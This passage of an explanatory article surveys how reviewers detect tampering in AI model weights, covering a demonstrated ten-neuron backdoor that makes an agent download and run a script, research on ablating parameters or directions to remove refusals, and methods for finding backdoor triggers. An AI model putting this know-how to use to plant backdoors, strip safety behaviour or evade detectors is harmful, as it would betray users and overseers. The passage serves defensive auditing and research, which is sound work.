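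Quantised copies need an extra step, because rounding alters most of the parameters. The reviewer can quantise the trusted reference with the same software and settings, then compare the two quantised files. If the settings are unknown, the reviewer has to decide whether the copy differs from the reference by more than rounding would produce.

### Ten neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model

In November 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, reported that he had planted hidden behaviour in Nemotron-Terminal-8B by altering ten neurons. In the test described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the model worked normally on a faulty server for three turns. When a particular error message then appeared, the model issued a command to download and run an external script. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique.

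A rough calculation shows how small the change was. The simple neuron described earlier has one list of incoming parameters and one list of outgoing ones. Many recent language models use neurons with a second incoming list, which makes three. Assume that this model does too, and that each list contains 4,096 numbers. The number of altered parameters is then at most

10 × 3 × 4,096 = 122,880

or about 123,000. As a share of 8 billion parameters, that is about 0.0015 per cent. At two bytes each, they take up about 250 kilobytes of a 16-gigabyte file.

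Subtracting the original weights makes the edit easy to find, because the differences are zero everywhere except in those 30 lists. TechRadar reports that such a comparison can reveal even the tiniest alterations. Papailiopoulos says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that reliable detection requires the original weights. Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

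Ordinary fine-tuning can change nearly every parameter slightly. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the same model on medical notes and each of the 8 billion parameters moves by 0.0001. Suppose also that the ten-neuron edit moves each of its parameters by 0.01. (Both figures are invented.) The hospital has changed about 65,000 times as many parameters. A common measure of the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

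- hospital: √8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 8.9
- ten-neuron edit: √122,880 × 0.01 ≈ 3.5

The hospital's change is larger by either measure, but it may only improve the model's medical vocabulary. The smaller change could give an attacker control of a company's server, yet a reviewer who approves every change below some total size would approve it.

Measuring the change separately for each list of 4,096 numbers makes the edit stand out. The hospital's training moves each list by √4,096 × 0.0001, or 0.0064, while the edit moves each of its 30 lists by 0.64, 100 times as far. Microsoft recommends looking for this pattern. Implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few lists, while legitimate fine-tuning spreads its changes "broadly and diffusely", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

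This is a useful way to decide where to look first, but it doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. A developer who adds a few new tokens to a model's vocabulary may also make large changes in a few places, and some popular fine-tuning methods update only certain blocks of the model. An attacker who uses ordinary fine-tuning leaves the same diffuse pattern as the hospital. Help Net Security's article on the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance describes the BadEngram attack, in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. That is 13 times the share in the ten-neuron example.

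Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection or false-positive rates for a related proposal to have AI agents look for suspicious weights. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attack designed to evade it. That objection applies less to subtracting the file's parameters from those of a trusted original, because an attacker can't alter a parameter without creating a difference. But the attacker can still try to make the difference look like ordinary training, and the reviewer then has to work out what the changed parameters do.

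### When there is no trusted original

Sometimes the reviewer has only the suspect file. The publisher may have deleted the original, or may never have released the checkpoint it started from. Copies held by other people can help. If several unrelated organisations downloaded the model at different times and their copies all have the same hash, someone is unlikely to have tampered with all of them since the release. The reviewer can also compare the file with an earlier version or a closely related model, but the differences will include every change made by legitimate training, and an edit to ten neurons may be hard to pick out.

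Without any reference to compare against, the reviewer can't tell what someone changed from what was always there. An unusual neuron might come from tampering or just from training, since large models contain many odd-looking neurons. The reviewer therefore has to search the whole model for signs of hidden behaviour. Microsoft released a scanner for this in February 2026 that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

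The problem is worse when the original developer is the suspect. If the developer put a backdoor in the model before signing it, the official release contains the backdoor too. The reviewer's copy will have the right hash and a valid signature, and subtracting the official release from it will give zero for every parameter. As in Thompson's compiler example, these checks rely on something the attacker controlled. F5 Labs raises this concern about Chinese open-weight models, but it applies to developers in any country.

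A reviewer in this position can still make some progress if the developer started from another organisation's weights. Subtracting those weights isolates everything the suspect developer changed, although there may be billions of small changes. If the developer trained the model from scratch, there is no outside checkpoint to subtract. The developer's earlier checkpoints would show how the weights changed during training, but they come from the same suspect and may already contain the backdoor.

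## Finding which parameters matter for safety

Subtracting a reference checkpoint can leave the reviewer with several billion changed parameters. Nobody can study them all, so it would help to know which ones the model's safety depends on. Localisation is the search for the parameters or components behind a behaviour. Researchers treat parameters as safety-critical if altering them changes safety behaviour much more than it changes general ability. They have mostly used refusals to measure safety behaviour, because refusals are easy to count.

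### Scoring each parameter

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated why small changes to a model so often weaken its refusals. They searched two of Meta's chat models, Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat, for parameters that contribute to refusals but to little else.

Their method needs two sets of examples. One pairs harmful instructions with refusals, and the other pairs ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each example, a program calculates the loss L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the paired response. L is therefore high when that response is unlikely. The program then scores every parameter w:

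I(w) = average over the examples of |w × ∂L/∂w|

Setting a parameter w to zero changes it by its full value, so multiplying w by the gradient ∂L/∂w estimates how much the loss would change without it. Taking the absolute value prevents the effects of a parameter that raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others from canceling out in the average.

The formula includes the parameter's value because the gradient alone can be misleading. If we rescale a neuron as before, doubling its incoming parameters and halving its outgoing ones, the model's answers stay the same but the gradients of the incoming parameters halve. The scores of those parameters don't change, because their values have doubled.

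The figures below are invented, with one example of each kind to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Parameter | Value | Gradient (safety) | Safety score | Gradient (general) | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.060 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| C | −0.30 | 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Parameter A matters for safety and parameter B for general ability. Parameter C has the highest safety score, but it matters even more for ordinary tasks, so removing it would make the model worse at everything. Some overlap is unavoidable because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can recognise the request as harmful and decline it.

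To separate the two, they list the parameters with the highest safety scores and remove any that also score highly for general ability. If a high score means 0.05 or more, the list starts with A and C, and C is removed because it also scores highly for general ability. A is one of the smallest numbers in the table, so someone reading the weight file would have no reason to pick it out.

The score is an approximation because the gradient may change as a parameter is reduced to zero, and because each parameter is scored with all the others held fixed. If either of two neurons is enough to make a model refuse, removing only one changes nothing, so the parameters of both can score close to zero even though removing both would end the refusals.

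### Switching parameters off

Wei and colleagues tested their scores by setting the selected parameters to zero (ablation) and measuring what the model could no longer do. Removing fewer than 3 per cent of Llama2-7B-chat's parameters raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from zero to over 90 per cent. Its average accuracy on six standard tests of general ability stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the intact model.

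They describe this as a mild loss, but a fall from 58 to 50 per cent would remove more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Half of those tests offer two possible answers and half offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5 per cent.

When Wei and colleagues removed the parameters with the highest safety scores, including those that general ability relied on, the model stopped refusing but also lost most of its general ability, with accuracy falling to about 35 per cent. They counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so gibberish would count too. A drop in refusals is therefore hard to interpret unless someone also checks that the model still works.

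They then tried to protect the parameters with the highest safety scores by freezing them, so that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples could not change them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse after this fine-tuning.

| Share of all parameters frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
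| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the safety-critical parameters helped when the model was trained on 10 examples but made almost no difference with 100, even when two-thirds of the model was frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that training created new routes around the original refusal mechanism. If so, a reviewer can't conclude that a model still refuses harmful requests just because its safety-critical parameters haven't changed.

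### A direction in the model's activity

Also in 2024, Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged the activations at one layer over many harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a single list of numbers, a direction that points from "harmless" towards "harmful". In many open chat models, erasing this direction from the activations was enough to stop the refusals, and adding it could make a model refuse harmless requests. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) summarises this finding and builds on it.

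Abu Shairah and colleagues used the same direction to strengthen refusals. They made a small permanent change to the weights of nine chat models to shift their activations towards that direction. The share of harmful instructions that Yi-6B-Chat refused rose from 81.3 to 99.5 per cent, while the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 99.6 to 97.7 per cent. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, refusals of harmful instructions rose by 8.9 percentage points and compliance with harmless ones fell by 7.2.

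Many parameters can contribute to a direction, because any neuron's outgoing weights may point partly along it. A reviewer could check whether an altered neuron's weights do. The result would be a clue about that neuron, but it wouldn't rule out an effect on refusals by some other path.

Researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough to account for refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who argue that several directions mediate refusal and together form a cone. A reviewer who checked only one of these directions could miss a change that acts through another.

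### Sorting units by what they do

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, score whole units instead of single parameters. They hypothesize that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and that a small number of units is enough for this.

One method scores each unit by how much its activation varies across a set of examples, without using gradients. A unit that responds in the same way to every input gives later layers no information about that input. Each unit gets one score on safety examples and another on general ones. Comparing the two scores separates units that serve only safety (like parameter A in the invented table), only general ability (B), both (C), or do little for either (D).

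The units that served only safety made up between 1.3 and 1.4 per cent of the total. Some units changed type when Li and Kim fine-tuned the model on a new task, so a reviewer with a list of safety units for a base checkpoint would have to recalculate it for each fine-tuned version. Freezing safety-critical units during fine-tuning only partly protected the model's refusals.

The hypothesis also raises the question of when a model chooses whether to answer. A model that starts to answer a harmful request may carry on. In an NC State press release, Li called for techniques that let a model keep reconsidering throughout its response whether to proceed. A reviewer who knows which units determine the initial choice still doesn't know whether the model can stop halfway through.

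### Copying weights from a safety-trained model

Ablation removes a component to show what a model loses without it. In August 2026, Zong and colleagues reported the opposite kind of experiment. They copied some of the weights from a safety-trained model into a model that had the same arrangement of layers but no safety training, then counted how many refusals carried over.

The experiment used two pairs of models. In each pair, weights from a safety-trained model were transplanted into another model to make a hybrid. RealSafe-R1-7B supplied the weights for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and saferlhf_ultra_sft supplied them for Llama-3.1-8B. The test used up to 30 prompts from each of three sets of harmful prompts, keeping only those that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. A hybrid should therefore refuse almost none of these prompts if the transplant had no effect,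 and almost all of them if it fully transferred the safety-trained model's refusals.

The main comparison was between attention weights and MLP weights. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, the part of each layer that consists of neurons.

| Source of the copied weights | Part copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | MLP | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
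| RealSafe-R1-7B | Attention | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | MLP | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | Attention | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In every case, the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. In a larger check on RealSafe with 100 harmful prompts, the hybrid with the MLP weights refused 61 and the hybrid with the attention weights refused 8. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 similarly chosen harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

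This result is harder to interpret because the two parts differ in size. Based on the models' published dimensions, the MLP weights outnumber the attention weights by about four to one in Llama-3.1-8B and seven to one in the Qwen-based pair, so copying the MLP weights transfers much more of the trained model. The comparison does not adjust for this. It shows that most of the transferable refusal behaviour came with the MLP weights, but not that an average MLP parameter matters more than an average attention parameter.

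Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied them one block at a time. They also ran six step-by-step searches, one for each combination of pair and prompt set. Each search started with the block that produced the most refusals when copied, then repeatedly added whichever remaining block produced the most refusals, until all the blocks were copied.

Block 3, which covers layers 8 to 11, came first in all six searches, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In one search, five blocks tied at three refusals each, and in another no block produced any, so block 3 won on a tie-break that counted other safe answers. In the larger check, it produced 13 refusals out of 100 and the next-best block produced 11.

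### Why importance depends on the rest of the model

In five of the six searches, copying another safety-trained block at some point reduced the number of refusals, which suggests that a block's contribution to refusal is not fixed. With weights from RealSafe and prompts from TwinPrompt, the hybrid refused 24 of 30 prompts with six blocks copied and 19 with all seven. With weights from saferlhf_ultra_sft and prompts from SGXSTest, copying the seventh block cut refusals from 8 to 4.

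Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, because the models generated text partly at random. All three searches end with the same hybrid, because the order of copying makes no difference once all seven RealSafe blocks have been copied. Yet on 30 harmless prompts from a separate test, OR-Bench, the three results for that hybrid were 3, 3 and 6 refusals, so randomness can change a result by three refusals. In three of the five searches with a drop, refusals fell by only one at a time, so each of those searches is weak evidence on its own.

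The results for single blocks are stronger evidence for the same point. On TwinPrompt, Zong and colleagues copied the eight blocks from saferlhf_ultra_sft one at a time and got three refusals in total. When they copied all eight together, they got 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. A reviewer who tested each block separately would have concluded that none of them mattered much.

Copying the same combination of layers can have different effects on different prompts. In the RealSafe pair, copying layer 8 alone gave 3 refusals on TwinPrompt, copying layer 10 alone gave 2, and copying both gave 7. On SGXSTest, the layers gave 5 and 1 refusals alone, but none together. These counts are small, so no single one deserves much weight, but the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with each parameter having a fixed importance for safety. A score describes what a parameter does in one checkpoint,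 on one set of examples, with the other parameters as they are.

If an update changes parameters in several layers, testing each change separately may show no loss of refusals even though the whole update causes one. A reviewer who compares the weights before and after the update therefore has to test the combination of changes that will run.

### Extracting a refusal circuit

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a search for refusal circuits, which it defines as small sets of components that can produce refusals on their own. The search began with base models. These already refuse some harmful requests, which suggests that part of the mechanism exists before post-training.

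Yu and colleagues' method attaches an on-off switch to each unit in the MLPs without changing the weights. An optimisation program then searches for switch settings where the part left on is as small as possible but still produces refusals, while the rest of the model complies with harmful requests. This divides the MLP units into a circuit, which is the part left on, and a remainder. Yu and colleagues tested this division on harmful requests from a dataset they had not used in the search.

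| Model | Share of units in the circuit | Refusals, whole model | Refusals, circuit | Refusals, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.74% | 48.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 35.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75% | 15.6% | 100% | 0% |

They also removed each circuit and ran the model on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 48 to 91 per cent for Llama, from 33 to 89 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 88 per cent for Mistral. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a much smaller effect, so the search had found units unusually important for refusal.

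The perfect scores in the table need more caution. The switches apply only to the MLPs, so every circuit kept the model's full attention mechanism. A damaged model that refused everything would also score 100 per cent on harmful requests, and the main text reports no test of the isolated circuits on harmless ones. The optimisation also rewarded dividing the model into a part that refuses and a part that complies. Its results show that such a division exists, but the intact model may not produce refusals in the same way.

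### Whether different searches find the same parameters

A reviewer would have more confidence in a list of safety-critical parameters if a second search produced the same list. Yu and colleagues ran their extraction several times on the same checkpoint and compared the circuits. All the circuits could produce refusals, but their average overlap was only 0.26 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 1,000 units each with this overlap would share about 410 units.

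Two random selections of that density would have an overlap of about 0.004, so the overlap between the circuits is clearly not due to chance. But most units in one circuit do not appear in the next. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly. A reviewer could therefore inspect every unit in one circuit and still miss an edit to another circuit that also produces refusal.

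They also followed a circuit through the early stages of safety training, starting each new search from the previous result. The overlap between circuits in neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. The circuits in the safety-trained checkpoints had an overlap of about 0.6 with the base model's circuit. A list of parameters that is reliable for one checkpoint therefore becomes less accurate as training continues.

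These are repeated runs of one method. Comparing different methods is harder because they count different things. Wei and colleagues' figure of 3 per cent refers to single parameters, which they call neurons. Li and Kim's 1.3 to 1.4 per cent refers to whole units. The circuits of under 1 per cent consist of rows in the MLP matrices and include no attention weights. These percentages therefore don't show that researchers have been tracing safety to an ever smaller part of the model.

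The methods sometimes give different results when compared. Wei and colleagues also tested how well a probe on each attention head (a parallel unit of the attention mechanism) could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions. The probes were over 95 per cent accurate on more than half of the heads. For the same loss of general ability, however, removing the most informative heads reduced refusals less than removing the parameters chosen by the value-times-gradient score. Many parts of the model contained information about harm but did not control refusals.

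Other researchers, whom Yu and colleagues cite, found that switching off a small set of attention heads is enough to remove refusal. Zong and colleagues found that transferring attention weights carried over very little of it. Both findings could be correct if the MLPs need attention to pass on the information that a request is harmful, but safety training mostly changes what the MLPs do with that information. Switching off those heads would then stop the refusals, but copying them into a model without safety training would not create any. Before relying on the term "safety-critical", a reviewer should ask whether it is based on switching components off or on transferring them.

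### Where a behaviour sits and where to change it

Researchers often check a localisation result by editing the component it points to, and treat the result as confirmed if the model's behaviour changes as intended. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) examined this reasoning for factual knowledge, such as which city is a country's capital. They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the component was necessary, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence for localisation is stronger.

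"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) reports that the layer where a fact appeared to be stored was a poor guide to which layer to edit. This makes sense because an edit can override a stored fact without changing it. Suppose a model normally retrieves "Canberra" in layer 6. Someone who wants it to answer "Sydney" can change layer 6, or change a later layer so that it overrides layer 6's output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the original answer came from.

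Some evidence suggests that localisation does help with refusals. Yu and colleagues gave models safety training that could change only the refusal circuit, then repeated the training so that it could change only an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer, with the figures after training averaged over four runs.

| Model | Before safety training | Circuit only | Random parameters only |
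|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

Training the circuit worked better than training the random parameters in all three models, so finding it had practical value. But training the random parameters also cut harmful answers by 42 to 68 per cent, so a developer can teach a model to refuse by changing parameters that no search has marked as important. Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests that fine-tuning can also undo refusals by changing such parameters.

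The benefit also depended on the test. In one Llama run, training the circuit cut the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 50.3 to 5.7 per cent, but on XSTest only from 64.5 to 62 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning, which could change parameters across the model, cut the XSTest rate to 50.5 per cent.

If an update changes parameters that several methods mark as important for refusal, the reviewer has good reason to test the model's refusals more thoroughly. An update that leaves all of those parameters unchanged may still have changed the model's refusals, so the reviewer needs to test them in that case too.

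### Refusal is only one part of safety

Identifying every parameter involved in refusal would still leave much of a model's safety unexamined. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, accepts that localisation supports the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not accept that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". Researchers have linked the components they found to refusal in particular model families and kinds of attack.

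Zheng and colleagues, cited by Abu Shairah and colleagues, found that models represent whether a request is harmful independently of whether they refuse it. A model might therefore recognise that a request is dangerous and help anyway. It might also refuse a harmless question because the wording resembles a dangerous one, as the RealSafe hybrid did. Counting only refusals of harmful requests misses these unnecessary refusals, and would give the best score to a model that refused everything.

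The gap is wider for agents, which act on a user's behalf by running commands or using other software. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, proposes asking whether an agent's action accomplished what the user intended, stayed within the authority the user had granted, and resisted control by an attacker. A test that records only whether the model refused or complied does not show whether the agent stayed within its authority.

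Suppose an employee asks an agent to free up space on a shared server, and it deletes a colleague's backups. The agent was right not to refuse, because the request was harmless. The harm came from an action the employee had no authority to approve. To find the parameters behind that kind of mistake, researchers would need to calculate scores from examples of agents respecting and exceeding their authority. The same argument applies to a coding model that inserts security holes or a model that gives confident but dangerous medical advice.

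Localisation can only find parameters for behaviour that appears in the examples. A reviewer who scored the edited Nemotron-Terminal-8B on harmful requests and refusals would have no particular reason to look at its ten altered neurons, which respond to a server's error message.

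## Looking for hidden behaviour in changed weights

A reviewer who has traced a change to ten neurons still has to find out what those neurons do, often without any example of the hidden behaviour. Some methods calculate which words the changed weights respond to. Others run the old and new versions of the model on the same text and compare their internal activity. A full audit can also search the training data and question the model.

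Researchers mostly test these methods on models in which they have planted a hidden behaviour. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. A reviewer of a downloaded model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour, so it also matters how often a method flags a model that has none.

### Reading a trigger without running the model

Testing a model reveals a backdoor trigger only if someone guesses the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, works out part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the suspect model.

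Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer in the question, and the models normally give the correct answer regardless of the suggestion. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the models agree with the user, even if the user suggests that Quito is the capital of Peru.

To learn this, the model has to notice the trigger, so some of the matrices that read incoming tokens must change how they respond to it. Let x be the list of numbers that reaches a layer when the model reads a particular token. A matrix W turns x into W·x. After fine-tuning, the matrix is W + ΔW and the result is W·x + ΔW·x, so the fine-tuning has added ΔW·x. The size of that addition gives the token a score:

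s = average of ‖ΔW·x‖ over the matrices that read the layer's input

Here ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares. Calculating x requires running a model, but Khilar uses the trusted base model for this. The program runs that model on every token in the vocabulary after each of five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results.

These scores are almost useless on their own. Any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to strengthen the responses to the same tokens, and the scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes the base model several times on clean data, subtracts the clean models from one another in pairs, and records what score each token normally gets. The token's final score is the number of standard deviations by which the suspect exceeds that norm:

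z = (s − clean average) / clean standard deviation

The figures below are invented.

| Token | Score in suspect | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| capital | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| ledger | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12.0 |

"Ledger" has the lowest raw score and by far the highest z. The program repeats the calculation at several early layers, keeps each token's highest z, and reports the top token made up of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it reported "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. A reviewer could then try likely phrases containing that word.

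Khilar wrote down the whole procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, both with fewer than 400 million parameters. The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each phrase from different random starting points. The procedure also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because they had learned the task poorly.

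The training data also included decoys, such as "Safety ledger:", which appeared as often as the trigger but came with normal answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases would have picked some of the decoys.

The reviewer needs the base model, five clean fine-tunes of it and a sixth to subtract from the suspect. The clean fine-tunes can use a different task from the suspect's, so a reviewer with the base model can make them. Making them would take much more work for a model of 8 billion parameters than for one of 360 million, and nobody knows whether the method would still succeed. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models of 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models of 7 billion; guessing scores 0.5.

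Khilar planted all of these backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned examples and did not test direct edits to the weights, like those in the ten-neuron case. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. These results are consistent with the theorem on undetectable backdoors, which concerns attackers who construct the weights in a special way.

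Finding the trigger is also different from finding the mechanism that responds to it. When Khilar restored every weight that the program had scanned to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. In another case, the scan still identified the old trigger in a model that had lost its backdoor. The scan detects what fine-tuning trained the model to recognise, so the reviewer has to run the model in isolation to learn whether the phrase has any effect.

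### Comparing two versions on the same text

A trigger word suggests when a model might misbehave but not what it would do. Model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to learn what a change does, can provide evidence about the behaviour itself. Anthropic compares it to an editor using a change tracker to read only the new entries in an encyclopedia's latest edition. The comparison is slightly too simple, because changed parameters can also alter what the unchanged ones contribute, as the experiments on transplanted weights showed.

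It still makes sense to start from the difference, because fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* argues that its effects should therefore be easier to understand than the whole model. The post discusses whether model diffing could have caught a real failure, an OpenAI update that made its model extremely sycophantic.

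Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves traces even when the model is reading about something else. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same random text and recorded the activations at one layer for the first few tokens. They then averaged the difference:

d = average over texts of (activation in fine-tuned model − activation in original)

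There are two simple ways to interpret d. The first, called the logit lens, is to apply the model's output layer directly to d, which gives a list of the tokens that d makes more likely. If the hospital in the earlier example had fine-tuned its model only on medical notes, this list might include "patient" and "dose" even though the text was about football. The second is to add a multiple of d to the model's activations while it writes and see what it writes about.

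The text Minder and colleagues' models wrote this way resembled the fine-tuning data in format and content. An AI agent given this evidence identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than agents that could only question the model. The tests covered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on false facts, secret words and other narrow material. Every comparison needs the original model, and researchers had chosen what to plant in every case.

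The method produces a description, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. It would correctly show that the hospital's model had learned about medicine, and the reviewer would have to decide whether anything in the description was cause for concern.

### What controls reveal

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weights, activations and output probabilities on the same backdoored models. They built all the models from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were a fixed reply, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person.

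Their weight-based method also starts from ΔW, but looks at what a layer writes instead of what it reads. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the difference has the strongest effect. The program then converts each direction d into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

token scores = U·J·d

where U is the model's output layer and J is a matrix that estimates what the layers in between do to d on average. The logit lens leaves out J, as if those layers changed nothing, which makes it unreliable in the early part of a model. The best method used a refined version of J, which averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives little weight to groups that produce incoherent lists.

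Tests of this method covered six backdoored models and a harder-to-detect version of each. In 11 of these 12 settings, the method's top ten tokens included one that named the hidden behaviour. If someone had trained a model to bring up whales, for instance, that token might be "whale".

Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for and scored how high it ranked, so 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate. A reviewer who doesn't know the word gets lists of tokens for many layers and has to notice that "whale" is more suspicious than the tokens around it. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that the score is a way to compare methods, not a detector, and that every method they tested failed on some backdoor or attempt at evasion.

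Their most useful addition for a reviewer is a set of control models. For each backdoored model, they trained another on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. If a method produces the same result for both models, it has detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

Two apparent successes failed this check. In one, words associated with refusals had seemed to reveal a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. In the other, a method that ranks tokens by how strongly the altered matrices respond to them had put the trigger first or second. The trigger ranked just as high in the control model, where it had no effect.

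That second method resembles Khilar's, so the same question applies to Khilar's results. The decoys partly answer it, because the program picked the trigger over phrases that were equally common in training. But a reviewer who gets a word from either method still has to test whether it triggers any hidden behaviour.

A more elaborate way to compare activations is to use a crosscoder, a separate network trained on the activity of both models. It breaks that activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and the reviewer looks for features that only the new version uses. According to Khilar, the method takes about 100 million pairs of tokens and tens of hours on a graphics processor. Khilar also cites an earlier study by Minder and others, which found two ways crosscoder training can distort the comparison, so some features that look new may also have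 been present in the original.

### Comparing neurons one by one

A reviewer can check what text now activates each altered neuron and what output that neuron makes more likely. In the ten-neuron example, the reviewer would hope to find a neuron that used to respond to something ordinary and now responds to the server's error message.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. To see what a neuron contributes, they used the passages that activate it most strongly, automated descriptions and the lens with the matrix J. None of this requires training another network on labelled examples.

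They tested it on models with three kinds of planted behaviour: backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. A reviewer should therefore look for familiar neurons that have become active in unexpected places, as well as neurons that seem new.

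Many researchers had given up on reading individual neurons because the same neuron often responds to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that this is less confusing when we consider what the neuron contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", which is correct for both John the Ripper and the evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

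Researchers at the startup Goodfire have reached a similar view. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as predictable units whose functions people can state concisely. One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons.

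Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Hindustan Times (*AI models may not be so opaque after all*) that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture from partly understood neurons. A neuron with an innocent meaning might contribute to something harmful when another neuron is active too. Shone and Dunlap themselves report that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after someone changes many neurons. So ten readable neurons could still be hard to understand as a group, though they are far easier to study than the hundreds of thousands in a whole model.

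The neuron comparison needs a clean base version of the model. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A reviewer who has labelled examples of the behaviour would normally do better to train a classifier on them.

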